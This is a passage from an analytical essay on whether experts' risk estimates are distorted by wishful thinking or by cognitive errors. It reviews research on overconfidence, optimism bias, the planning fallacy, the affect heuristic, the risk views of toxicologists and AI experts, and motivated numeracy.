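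The stakes in the laboratory were also tiny, but the experiments do not show that an expert with a million dollars of shares would be far more biased than a student with a candy bar. A loss fifty times as large produced no clear increase in wishful thinking, and Mayraz had too few sessions with different stakes to tell whether larger ones increased the bias. Larger stakes may matter more outside the laboratory, where they last for years and shape what people read and whom they talk to, but an hour-long experiment cannot measure that.

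The forensic study is the best guide because its participants were professionals judging a real kind of risk. But they scored individual offenders on instruments they knew well, rather than estimating the probability of something that had never happened. An expert on catastrophic risk has no such scoring manual to limit her discretion, which is a reason to expect at least as much bias. However, she may also have no lawyer who wants a particular answer from her, and she can have mixed feelings about which answer would be favourable.

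## Overconfidence and optimism: errors with two possible causes

Overconfidence and optimism are two of the best-known errors in human forecasts, and psychologists have proposed both motivational and cognitive causes for each. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had used "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. For example, a student who got three quiz questions right might think she got five. Overplacement is wrongly thinking that one is better than other people, as when she thinks she came first but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one knows the answer. She is overprecise if she gives a range for her score on each of many quizzes, is 90% sure of each range, and most of the ranges miss.

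Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each and paid them for accurate estimates under a quadratic scoring rule. On hard quizzes, the students scored 0.71 on average and thought they had scored 1.50. On easy ones, they scored 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. If people overestimated their scores because they wanted to have done well, they should have overestimated them on the easy quizzes too.

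Moore and Healy's explanation does not involve wishful thinking. Suppose a student expects to score 5 on a quiz. Afterward, she estimates her score by giving one-fifth of the weight to that expectation and four-fifths to a roughly accurate sense of how she did. If she scored 1 on a hard quiz, she will guess 1.8, and if she scored 9 on an easy one, she will guess 8.2. She knows less about how others did, so she relies more on her expectation for them and might guess that they scored 3 on the hard quiz and 7 on the easy one. She therefore overestimates her score on the hard quiz while believing that she did worse than everyone else. In one study they cite, students on average gave themselves a 6% chance of beating a fellow student at a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

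Poor information has a similar effect on estimates of danger. People overestimate many small risks, such as dying in the coming year, even though they presumably want them to be small. But Moore and Healy admit that their theory "has little to say" about overprecision, the form of overconfidence that matters most when experts give ranges.

### A narrow range and a displaced one

Suppose an expert has to give a 90% range for the number of successful cyberattacks on an industry next year. Her evidence supports a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and she hopes the number will be low. The table compares the range her evidence supports with three faulty ones.

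| Range | Chance that it contains the truth | Chance that the truth is higher | Chance that the truth is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the evidence, 67 to 133 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Too narrow, 86 to 114 | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| Displaced downward, 47 to 113 | 74% | 26% | Under 1% |
| Narrow and displaced, 66 to 94 | 34% | 62% | 4% |

An analyst with many such ranges and their outcomes could distinguish these errors. If the ranges are too narrow, outcomes will fall outside them on both sides, whereas if they are displaced, the misses will be mostly on one side. Misses on one side don't prove that the expert had a preference, because she would make the same error if attacks were increasing every year and she kept her estimates too close to the previous year's count.

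The distinction is harder to draw when the answer is a single probability. Moore and Healy give the example of asking people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure they are. In such a question, being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. If the evidence supports a 10% probability of a disaster and an expert says 1%, she is both too sure that it won't happen and too optimistic, and her estimate alone gives no way to separate the two errors.

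### Why people give narrow ranges

In the studies that Moore and Healy review, ranges that people are 90% sure of contain the truth less than half the time. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed this partly to anchoring. Someone asked how many foreign cars Americans imported in 1968 might guess 900,000, then add and subtract a few hundred thousand to get a range. The range is too narrow because she doesn't move far enough from her first guess.

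Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, tested whether having a best guess in mind makes people's ranges too narrow. Writing down their best guess first made people less overconfident, whereas this explanation predicts no improvement and possibly more overconfidence. Other participants saw someone else's best guess, which pulled their estimates toward it but did not make them more overconfident than people who saw no guess. In this study, then, an anchor affected where people put their ranges but did not cause the ranges to be too narrow.

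Block and Harper suggest instead that people misjudge how good they are at estimating. In their first experiment, 100 students gave ranges they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true value. For familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, 49% of the ranges contained it. For unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore, only 29% did, or 38% if the students had read a warning against overconfidence. The students made their ranges much wider for unfamiliar quantities, which shows they knew they were less informed, but the ranges were still too narrow.

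*The naïve intuitive statistician* offers a different cognitive explanation. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) proposes that people describe the evidence they have accurately, but forget that a small sample can misrepresent the whole. Suppose an expert remembers four comparable years and gives the range from the lowest to the highest as her 90% range. If next year is like those years, the chance that it falls inside the range of n earlier ones is

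(n − 1) / (n + 1)

which is only 60% for four years. She would need 19 years to reach 90%.

This theory also explains why the form of the question matters. If an analyst asks the same expert how likely attacks are to exceed 110, the expert can answer with the share of remembered years in which they did. That share may be wrong, but it is not systematically too high or too low. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, note that people's probability judgments are often fairly realistic, but that people are extremely overconfident when asked to produce ranges. A general wish to seem knowledgeable does not obviously predict this difference, since people could show off in either format.

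*Wide of the Mark* examined beliefs about chance events with known odds and found that people spread their probabilities too widely, the opposite of overprecision. This is hard to explain if people simply like to be precise. It makes more sense if overprecision comes from relying on one's own incomplete knowledge, as someone recalling four years of attacks has to do.

### Rewards for sounding sure

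An expert may also have social reasons to give a narrow range. A regulator would probably replace an adviser who predicted "between 10 and 1,000 attacks". Yaniv and Foster, in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, argue that people who communicate estimates trade accuracy against informativeness, so researchers should judge a range partly by how useful it is to the listener. An expert who narrows her range to be helpful may privately know that it's too narrow. This motive doesn't favor higher or lower estimates, so it would narrow the range without shifting it up or down.

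*A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) found that overconfident people gained higher status in groups, partly because they behaved in ways that made them look competent. Increasing people's desire for status also made them more overconfident. This is experimental evidence that a motive can cause overconfidence, but the studies concerned overplacement, the belief that one is better than others. Moore and Healy's results give reason not to assume that overprecision has the same cause.

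Experts who are only pretending to be sure should stop when acting on the pretence would hurt them. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* inferred people's certainty from how far they moved an estimate when errors in one direction were penalized more. Suppose the penalty for underestimating the attacks is three times the penalty for overestimating them. Given the evidence in the table, the expert should report about 113, but she will report only about 106 if she really believes the range from 86 to 114. The participants also moved their estimates too little for what they knew. Their overprecision was therefore probably sincere, although a wish for status could have produced that belief.

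A cognitive cause of narrow ranges has stronger support overall, because it explains the effects of familiarity and question format. Concern for status may well narrow ranges further on an expert panel, where colleagues are listening, but the evidence for that is less direct.

### Safer than average

Optimism involves a direction as well as a degree of certainty. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked students to rate how likely various events were to happen to them compared with their peers. On average, they rated themselves more likely to experience good events, such as professional recognition, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as a stomach ulcer. Because a group cannot be safer than its own average, psychologists took this as evidence of unrealistic optimism.

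Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argue that unbiased people can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons. Imagine 100 students whose average risk of an ulcer is 5%. Ten have a family history and a 41% risk, the other ninety have a 1% risk, and all of them know their own risk exactly. The ten are 36 percentage points above average and the ninety are 4 points below, so the differences cancel:

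10 × 36 − 90 × 4 = 0

Now the students have to answer on a scale from −3 ("much less likely than average") to +3 ("much more likely"). The ninety choose −1 and the ten choose +3, the highest answer available. The average is

(10 × 3 − 90 × 1) / 100 = −0.6

and the group looks optimistic, although nobody has made a mistake. To balance the ninety, the ten would each have had to answer +9. A small sample can make this worse by missing the high-risk students altogether, which happens about 12% of the time when a researcher draws 20 people from a large population with the same proportions.

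The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about rare good events, because most of them correctly say that they are less likely than average to experience one. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people thought rare events were less likely to happen to them than to others, even when the events were desirable, and common events more likely, even when they were undesirable. Wishful thinking predicts the opposite in both cases. Apart from the statistical artefact, the pattern may also arise because people think about their own chances and forget that the event is just as rare or common for everyone else.

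Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ran five studies that controlled for the statistical problems and found no optimism. This counts against Weinstein's method more than against optimism in general. Simmons and Massey (2012) compared football fans' predictions with those of neutral observers, rather than using comparisons with an average, and still found the fans optimistic.

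The artefact could mislead an analyst who surveys AI companies. If one company in ten is so careless that it causes most of the accidents, the other nine can all be safer than average. If 90% of the companies surveyed claimed to be safer than average, it would look like self-deception, but they could all be right.

### Do people learn more from good news?

In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues reported a different sign of optimism. Participants estimated their own chance of suffering a bad event, such as a serious illness, then learned how often it happens to people like them and estimated again. The researchers counted an average below the first estimate as good news and one above it as bad news. Participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news. This result is part of the evidence for the disputed claim that motives distort the final revision of a belief.

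Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) used simulations in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* to argue that the method was unsound, and they found no bias in five experiments of their own. One difficulty is that the average can be lower than someone expected but still higher than her estimate of her own risk. Suppose two people think the average risk of an illness is 15%. One believes her healthy habits halve her risk, and the other believes his family history triples his. When they learn that the average is 10%, both sensibly reduce their own estimates by a third.

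| | Person with healthy habits | Person with a family history |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of own risk | 7.5% | 45% |
| Average risk, as the researchers report it | 10% | 10% |
| How the researchers class the news | Bad | Good |
| Second estimate of own risk | 5% | 30% |
| Apparent response to the news | 2.5 points the wrong way | 15 points the right way |

The news was good for both of them, but the first person seems to have ignored a warning. An experimenter who averaged such people would wrongly conclude that they learned from good news and resisted bad news. If both had instead thought that the average was 5%, they would have doubled their own estimates and looked pessimistic. But people often overestimate rare risks, so rare events are more likely to produce apparent optimism.

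Garrett (2017) answered this objection with a version of the task in which participants estimated both their own risk and the average risk. The study found an optimistic bias whichever estimate was used to classify the news. This addresses the misclassification in the table, but Shah and colleagues had also made the broader claim that any test of biased updating faces fundamental difficulties.

Critics then tested events that are neither good nor bad. Optimism cannot explain a lopsided response to neutral events, so one would suggest that the task itself creates the pattern. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) reported such a response in *Optimism where there is none*. Garrett and Sharot (2023) reanalysed those data and concluded that they showed no such bias. They also found no bias when they ran the original task with neutral events, and they criticised Burton and colleagues' statistical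 models.

The failed replication weakens the critics' case because it suggests that the task does not automatically produce lopsided updating. The question remains open, since an artefact that depends on how rare the events are and what people already believe about them could appear with one set of events and not another. Even if the bias is real, this task shows it only in people's views of their own futures. An expert who estimates how often an industry will be attacked is not judging her own exposure, and may respond to news differently.

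When Burton and colleagues' results came out, co-author Punit Shah told Medical Xpress (2021) that governments were using optimism bias to manage time and cost projections for large projects, and that they should first re-examine the evidence. But large projects often do finish late, and planners can correct for that without deciding whether people are optimistic by nature.

### Why projects finish late

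In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. They imagined how the work would go instead of recalling how long similar work had taken, and they attributed earlier delays to causes that seemed irrelevant to the new task. Someone with no strong wish to finish early could make the same errors. But people usually care more about finishing their own work than about a stranger finishing his, so a motive could also explain the difference between the two forecasts.

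Professionals make the same error. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (MacDonald, 1995) describes a study by Kidd in which engineers and technicians forecast how long planned overhauls would take. Even the latest estimates in the engineers' 95% ranges were too early, so the ranges were centered too early and very likely too narrow as well.

MacDonald also describes Byram's attempts to correct people's forecasts of how long it would take to assemble a computer stand. Byram had people list possible surprises, estimate each part of the job separately, or give optimistic and pessimistic forecasts alongside a best guess. None of these methods made a significant difference. In another of Byram's studies, people lowered their forecasts further once they had to do the task themselves, perhaps because they wanted a tedious job to be short. The failure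 of the cognitive remedies is only weak evidence for a motive, because a remedy can also fail if it targets the wrong cognitive cause.

MacDonald ran a more direct test under the supervision of Roger Buehler, who had developed the cognitive account. Participants solved two timed sets of anagrams and predicted how long a third set would take. MacDonald offered some a prize for finishing quickly, some a prize for an accurate prediction, some both and some neither. In the second of her two experiments, the prize for speed led people to predict shorter times, but it also made them work faster. A shorter forecast is therefore not enough to show bias. If the prize cuts the average forecast from ten minutes to eight and the average time taken from twelve minutes to ten, people still underestimate by two minutes, so they are no more optimistic than before.

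Oddly, the prize for accuracy increased the optimistic error in the first experiment, largely because participants took longer to finish. This did not happen in the second experiment. MacDonald's evidence about what people were thinking is more informative. People offered a prize for accuracy tended to average their past times, while those offered a prize for speed tended to dismiss their past times and expect to improve. Neglecting past experience is the standard cognitive explanation of the planning fallacy, and here a reward seems to have encouraged it, much as Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning would predict.

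Other evidence points toward a motive. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2016), in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, take the idea that people enjoy expecting good outcomes and apply it to planning. Their model predicts that rewards for speed make forecasts more optimistic and rewards for accuracy make them less so. They report that Byram's published experiments agree with both predictions, and that a 1997 study by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald agrees with the second. *Motivated Procrastination* describes a four-week experiment in which participants had to complete a tedious task of unknown length. The researchers did not pay participants to hurry, but varied how much room they had for motivated reasoning. Participants with more room were more optimistic about the work and, as a result, put off more of it.

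The planning fallacy probably has both cognitive and motivational causes, and either can lead people to forget about past delays. An engineer may forget them because she is focused on the details of the current plan, or because she wants the project approved.

### Reading a single estimate

An expert's estimate of expected harm can be low even if her best guess is not. Suppose her evidence supports a median estimate of $10 million in damage from an attack, with a 90% range from $1 million to $100 million. If the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve, the average damage is about $27 million, because rare large losses raise it. If she keeps the same median but narrows her range to between $3.2 million and $32 million, the average drops to about $13 million. Overprecision alone has halved the estimated harm, but an analyst who saw only the average might suspect her of wishful thinking.

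A narrow range is weak evidence of an expert's motives, because people without any stake give narrow ranges too. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an expert's wishes have affected her answer. If 90% of experts with such wishes give ranges that are too narrow, and 80% of other experts do, then a narrow range raises the chance only to 22%. A surprisingly low best guess might be more informative. If 60% of experts who want a low number would give one, and 30% of the others would, the chance rises to 33%. It is still twice as likely that her wishes had no effect, and in practice the analyst would have to guess all of these percentages.

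An analyst can widen an expert's range without knowing why it is too narrow. If similar experts' 90% ranges have contained the true value only half the time, and their errors follow a bell curve around their best guesses, the ranges should be about 2.4 times as wide. Moving the best guess is riskier, because the analyst has to know which way it is wrong and by how much. She could estimate both from a record of misses on one side, even without knowing their cause, but not from a single optimistic number.

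## Feelings about a technology and judgments of its risk and benefit

People tend to rate technologies they consider more beneficial as less risky. They give vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays high ratings for benefit and low ones for risk, and do the opposite for cigarettes, alcohol and food additives. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) attributes this inverse relation to the affect heuristic, in which people judge something's risks and benefits from their overall good or bad feeling about it. If this explanation is right, an expert who likes a technology could underestimate its risk even without having a stake in it.

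The inverse relation between people's ratings of risk and benefit is puzzling because the two are probably positively correlated in the real world. People accept great danger only for a large benefit, and governments tend to ban things that are dangerous and nearly useless. Suppose that technologies are equally likely to have any of the four combinations of high or low risk and high or low benefit, so that risk and benefit are uncorrelated. If governments ban everything with high risk and low benefit, the correlation among the remaining technologies is +0.5. But Finucane and colleagues only hypothesise a positive correlation, and some dangerous products with little benefit, such as cigarettes, are still legal. The inverse relation therefore doesn't prove that people's ratings are wrong.

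In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic found that the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was linked to people's general feelings about each hazard. Those who liked an activity tended to rate its risk as low and its benefit as high, and those who disliked it did the reverse. However, someone who has concluded that nuclear power is safe and useful will probably come to like it, so the judgments could cause the feeling. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feelings cause the judgments.

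### Less time and one-sided information

In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risk and benefit of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, to Australian society. About half, chosen at random, had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Finucane and colleagues expected these students to deliberate less and so rely more on their feelings.

| Correlation between risk and benefit | With time pressure | Without time pressure |
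|---|---|---|
| Across items, using the group's average ratings | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Across items, using one person's ratings (average of all people) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people, for one item (average of all items) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The first two rows leave out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings had a large influence on the results. Time pressure strengthened the inverse relation in every row, though the difference in the second row narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlation across people became more negative for 19 of the 23 items. For alcohol it was −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the figures for single items are imprecise.

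In the second experiment, 219 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each student read only that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high, or that the benefits were low. A passage describing nuclear power's good safety record lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not mention benefits.

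Individual students responded less consistently. The passages moved the target rating in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered replication of the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in the rating that the passage did not address.

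| Information in the passage | Prediction | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit rating falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rating rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk rating falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rating rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions were correct. The exception was that people who read that a technology had little benefit lowered their benefit ratings but did not raise their risk ratings. The original experiment had a similar exception for nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a low benefit may not arouse much feeling, or that people know that technologies with little benefit are seldom very risky.

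The replication is good evidence that information about a technology's risk can change people's view of its benefit, and that information about a large benefit can make the technology seem less risky to them. But Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original showed that feelings caused these changes.

### An overall verdict without feelings

People might instead give a net judgment whatever the question. Asked how risky X-rays are, someone may answer how risky they are after allowing for their usefulness. Suppose she has separate impressions of each technology's risk, r, and benefit, b, but reports r − wb as the risk and b − wr as the benefit. If r and b are unrelated and vary equally from one technology to another, the correlation between her reported ratings is

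−2w / (1 + w²)

If she subtracts only a fifth of one impression from the other (w = 0.2), the correlation is −0.38, which is about as strong as the inverse relation in a typical student's ratings.

Finucane and colleagues designed the time-pressure experiment to rule out this explanation, because weighing risks against benefits takes deliberation. But someone who decided years ago that nuclear power was worth having could recall that verdict in five seconds. The second experiment doesn't rule it out either, because it compared the affect heuristic with a cognitive account in which information about risk leaves the benefit rating unchanged. If people report net judgments, learning that the risk is low will also raise their benefit ratings. Efendic and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that people take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

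### Is a feeling a motive?

Even if feelings cause the inverse relation, they may not be motives. Finucane and colleagues compare the affect heuristic to availability, because a feeling can be a cue to danger even for someone who wants no particular answer. This would make the affect heuristic a cognitive bias, whereas Montibeller and von Winterfeldt classify affect as motivational. On the motivational reading, a person who likes nuclear power wants it to be safe and looks for reasons to believe it is. Finucane and colleagues leave some room for this reading by also drawing on theories in which feelings motivate thought and action.

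The two explanations differ on what should happen when people have more time to think. If people use a feeling as a shortcut, they should rely on it less. If they want to reach a particular conclusion, more thought may not reduce the bias and could even increase it, as Kunda suspected. The students' judgments of risk and benefit were less inversely related without time pressure, which favours the shortcut explanation. However, the result would be the same if hurried students recalled judgments they had already formed.

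The two explanations also make different predictions about fear. Someone who uses fear as a cue should overestimate a danger, while someone who wants to be safe should underestimate it. Efendic and colleagues cite a study in which photographs of houses in flooded regions increased people's perception of risk, as the cue explanation predicts. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people threatened with electric shocks or losses underestimated the danger, which suggests wishful thinking. Both processes may be real, and in a frightened expert they could partly cancel each other out.

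Moods provide another test of whether the bias is motivational or cognitive. People might treat a mood as a cue to danger even when its cause is unrelated to the technology, but such a mood gives them no reason to want nuclear power to be safe. An earlier study found a stronger inverse relation between judged risk and benefit among people in a negative mood, but Efendic and colleagues found a stronger one among people who felt more pleasant. However, few of their participants were in a bad mood, and they measured moods instead of changing them.

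A cleaner test would separate liking a technology from standing to gain by it. Researchers could promise some people payment if a regulator approved an unfamiliar technology, and give others a pleasant impression of it but no payment. If people use their feelings as a cue to risk, the group with the pleasant impression should give lower risk ratings. If the group promised payment also gave lower ratings without feeling warmer toward the technology, wishful thinking would better explain that group's ratings.

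### Toxicologists

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public. Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015) wrote in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits* that it was still unclear how far expertise changes the inverse relation. The largest body of evidence about experts' attitudes to risk comes from surveys of toxicologists, who study the harmful effects of chemicals.

*Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which 312 of the British Toxicology Society's 857 members rated the health risks of 29 hazards. They gave cigarettes and asbestos high ratings but considered most chemical hazards small, and 93% agreed that chemicals had improved people's health more than they had harmed it. Earlier surveys in Canada had found that toxicologists saw far less risk in every hazard than the public did, and had more favourable attitudes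 to chemicals. The affect heuristic predicts this combination of low perceived risk and favourable attitudes, but we would also expect it if toxicologists have learned that most exposures are harmless. The British survey did not ask toxicologists to rate the benefit of each hazard, so it can't show whether their judgments of risk and benefit were inversely related.

Toxicologists who gave higher risk ratings overall were more likely to believe that society had seen only "the tip of the iceberg" of chemical risks, with a correlation of 0.42. They also evaluated test results for two chemicals identified only by letters. Their overall risk ratings were only weakly correlated with their judgments of how toxic, carcinogenic or acceptable these chemicals were. The correlations were 0.13 to 0.14 in size, so general attitudes accounted for about 2% of the variation in each judgment. This may be because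 expertise limits the influence of feelings, but people are also unlikely to have strong feelings about unnamed chemicals.

When an animal test found cancer, members of the public became much more confident that animal tests apply to humans, while toxicologists became less confident. The table shows the share of British toxicologists who agreed with each claim.

| Employer | Animals' reactions reliably predict humans' | A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans |
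|---|---|---|
| Industry | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Government | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Universities | 36.9% | 39.3% |

Industry toxicologists seem to trust animal tests less when the results are ones their employers would not like. But government toxicologists, whose employers do not sell chemicals, also became more doubtful. They could have had a good scientific reason, since 85.5% of all respondents believed that some animals in these tests develop cancer only because the doses are so high.

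Other differences between employers are also hard to explain by financial interest alone. Academics were more likely than industry toxicologists to see at least a moderate risk in prescription drugs and workplace chemicals, and also in alcohol and suntanning, which most chemical companies have little reason to defend. Industry toxicologists may be more relaxed about risk in general, or more relaxed people may choose to work in industry. Women rated almost every hazard as riskier than men did and made up a larger share of the academics than of the industry toxicologists, so gender may explain part of the difference between employers. Slovic and colleagues conclude that only further research could separate these causes.

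In *Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998), 19 senior managers of a large British chemical company rated risks even lower than the members of the toxicology society had. Managers have a larger stake in chemicals and less training in toxicology, so their stake or a favourable feeling is a more plausible explanation for their low ratings than superior knowledge. But the sample was small and came from one company, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the managers' feelings about chemicals from the effect of what they stood to gain.

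### Ratings of AI

AI researchers differ from the public in much the same way as toxicologists do. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts generally considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value.

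The experts may know more about AI, like it more, or have chosen to study it because they already expected it to do good. Their careers also depend on AI, so even academics can have a stake. The two groups evaluated some scenarios similarly, such as AI making medical diagnoses and criminals using AI, but differed more about AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions. A general liking for AI can't easily explain why the gap varied so much between scenarios, unless people's feelings also depend on the application.

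The risk ratings are not probabilities. Brauner and colleagues asked separately how likely each scenario was, and experts judged the scenarios more likely than the public did, but less risky. An analyst therefore can't use a difference in risk ratings to work out how far feelings would shift a probability in a risk model.

Differences between two groups' averages also don't show whether risk and benefit have an inverse relation within either group. For that, researchers have to calculate correlations, and the answer can depend on whether they compare people or applications. In this invented example, an enthusiast and a sceptic rate three uses of AI on a ten-point scale:

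| Application | Enthusiast's risk | Enthusiast's benefit | Sceptic's risk | Sceptic's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Diagnosing illness | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Driving lorries | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Both people think that the riskier applications are more beneficial, so the correlation between risk and benefit across applications is positive. Yet for every application, the person who sees more risk sees less benefit, so the correlation across people is negative. A general feeling about AI could explain the negative correlation even though neither person's own ratings show one.

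Correlations across applications also depend on which applications researchers include in a survey. Criminal uses of AI really do have high risks and few benefits for society, so adding more of them could make the correlation more negative without any change in how people feel about AI.

A negative correlation across people between ratings of risk and benefit is better evidence of a general attitude, but honest disagreement can also produce this correlation. Someone who thinks AI systems make many mistakes should expect a diagnostic system to harm more patients and help fewer, while someone who thinks they are reliable should expect the opposite. To test whether feelings also affect the ratings, researchers would have to ask participants how often they expect the system to be wrong, then compare the ratings of people who give the same answer but like AI to different degrees.

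## Group identity and one-sided reasoning among sophisticated people

An expert with no shares in a company and no strong feelings about its technology can still have a reason to favour one answer, because people she depends on may share a view of the risk. Assessing evidence in ways that protect one's standing in such a group is called identity-protective cognition. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells his colleagues that he is anxious about climate change. They might well shun him, and his opinion makes no difference to the climate, so he would probably be better off sharing their view, whether or not it is true.

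Myside bias is the tendency to search for, weigh and produce evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Like "confirmation bias", the term describes a pattern of reasoning that can have several causes, whereas "identity-protective cognition" names a motive. A toxicologist who looks for mistakes only in studies that contradict her may fear losing her colleagues' respect, but she could do the same even if she didn't care what anyone thought of her.

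Psychologists disagree about how much motivated reasoning depends on identity. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the view that even a coffee drinker who dismisses bad news about coffee is protecting his identity as a coffee drinker. But they also cite evidence of motivated reasoning in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the participants' identities.

### Science literacy and disagreement

Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults to test a common explanation of public disagreement about climate change, that people don't understand the science. Participants rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and took tests of basic science knowledge and numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. The survey also measured their outlooks. "Hierarchical individualists" favour clear social ranks and dislike collective interference with individuals, while "egalitarian communitarians"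 favour equality and collective attention to people's needs.

People with higher test scores were slightly less worried and more divided, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the disagreement. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4. Higher scores were correlated with less concern in the first group (−0.12) and slightly more concern in the second (0.08). The gap between the groups' ratings of nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

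These correlations are small. Test scores account for only about 1% of the variation within each group, so most of the gap must already exist among people who know little science. The survey also can't show that better-informed people used their knowledge to defend their group. They may have read more of their own side's arguments, or answered more carefully, which would widen the gap because careless answers pull both groups' averages toward the middle of the scale. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said it needed experimental tests.

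### The same numbers about skin cream and gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults, each of whom saw a table of results and had to say which conclusion it supported. Some participants read that the results came from a trial of a skin cream. Others read that they compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem:

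| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Crime increased in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of those without it, so the data support the conclusion that gun control reduced crime. Participants could reach the opposite conclusion by comparing the 223 cities with gun control where crime increased with only the 75 where it decreased, or with only the 107 cities without gun control where it increased. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer, but both shortcuts still gave the wrong one.

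Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. In the skin cream problem, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, and 75% of those in the top tenth for numeracy were right. In the gun problem, only 57% of the top tenth were right, and their accuracy depended on whether the correct answer suited their politics. Less numerate partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to be right when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. Among more numerate partisans, the gap was 45 points.

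Kahan and colleagues explain this by the effort the calculation takes. Suppose the tempting answer is that the ban reduced crime. A numerate conservative dislikes that answer, so he works out the percentages and finds that they support his side. If the tempting answer is that the ban increased crime, he accepts it without calculating. A less numerate conservative is more likely to make the mistake in both cases, because he can't find the correct answer even when he would welcome it.

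The evidence that numeracy increased the bias is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. The 20-point difference, between 45 and 25 points, has a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points. Only about 110 participants were in the top tenth for numeracy, and about half of them would have seen the gun problem, so the estimate depends heavily on a few people and on the statistical model. Numerate people might also rely more on their prior beliefs about gun control, which could produce the same result without group loyalty.

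### What ability does to the bias

More able people can be more accurate than others and still be just as one-sided. The invented figures below show the percentage of people who interpret a table correctly. The bias is their accuracy when the right answer is welcome minus their accuracy when it is unwelcome.

| | Right answer is welcome | Right answer is unwelcome | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate people | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
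| More numerate people, if ability increases the bias | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| More numerate people, if ability fails to reduce the bias | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| More numerate people, if ability reduces the bias | 70% | 68% | 2 points |

In all three cases, the more numerate people give more correct answers, even when those answers are unwelcome. A study that finds them more accurate overall therefore doesn't show that they are less biased.

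The gun control experiment supports the claim that ability increases the bias, but other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce that result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful independent replication, in Australia, six papers that failed to find the effect, and three with mixed results. They count Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, as mixed, whereas *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* counts it as not finding the effect.

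Kahan and his co-authors had suggested that some of the failures came from small samples that did not represent typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. They assigned each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

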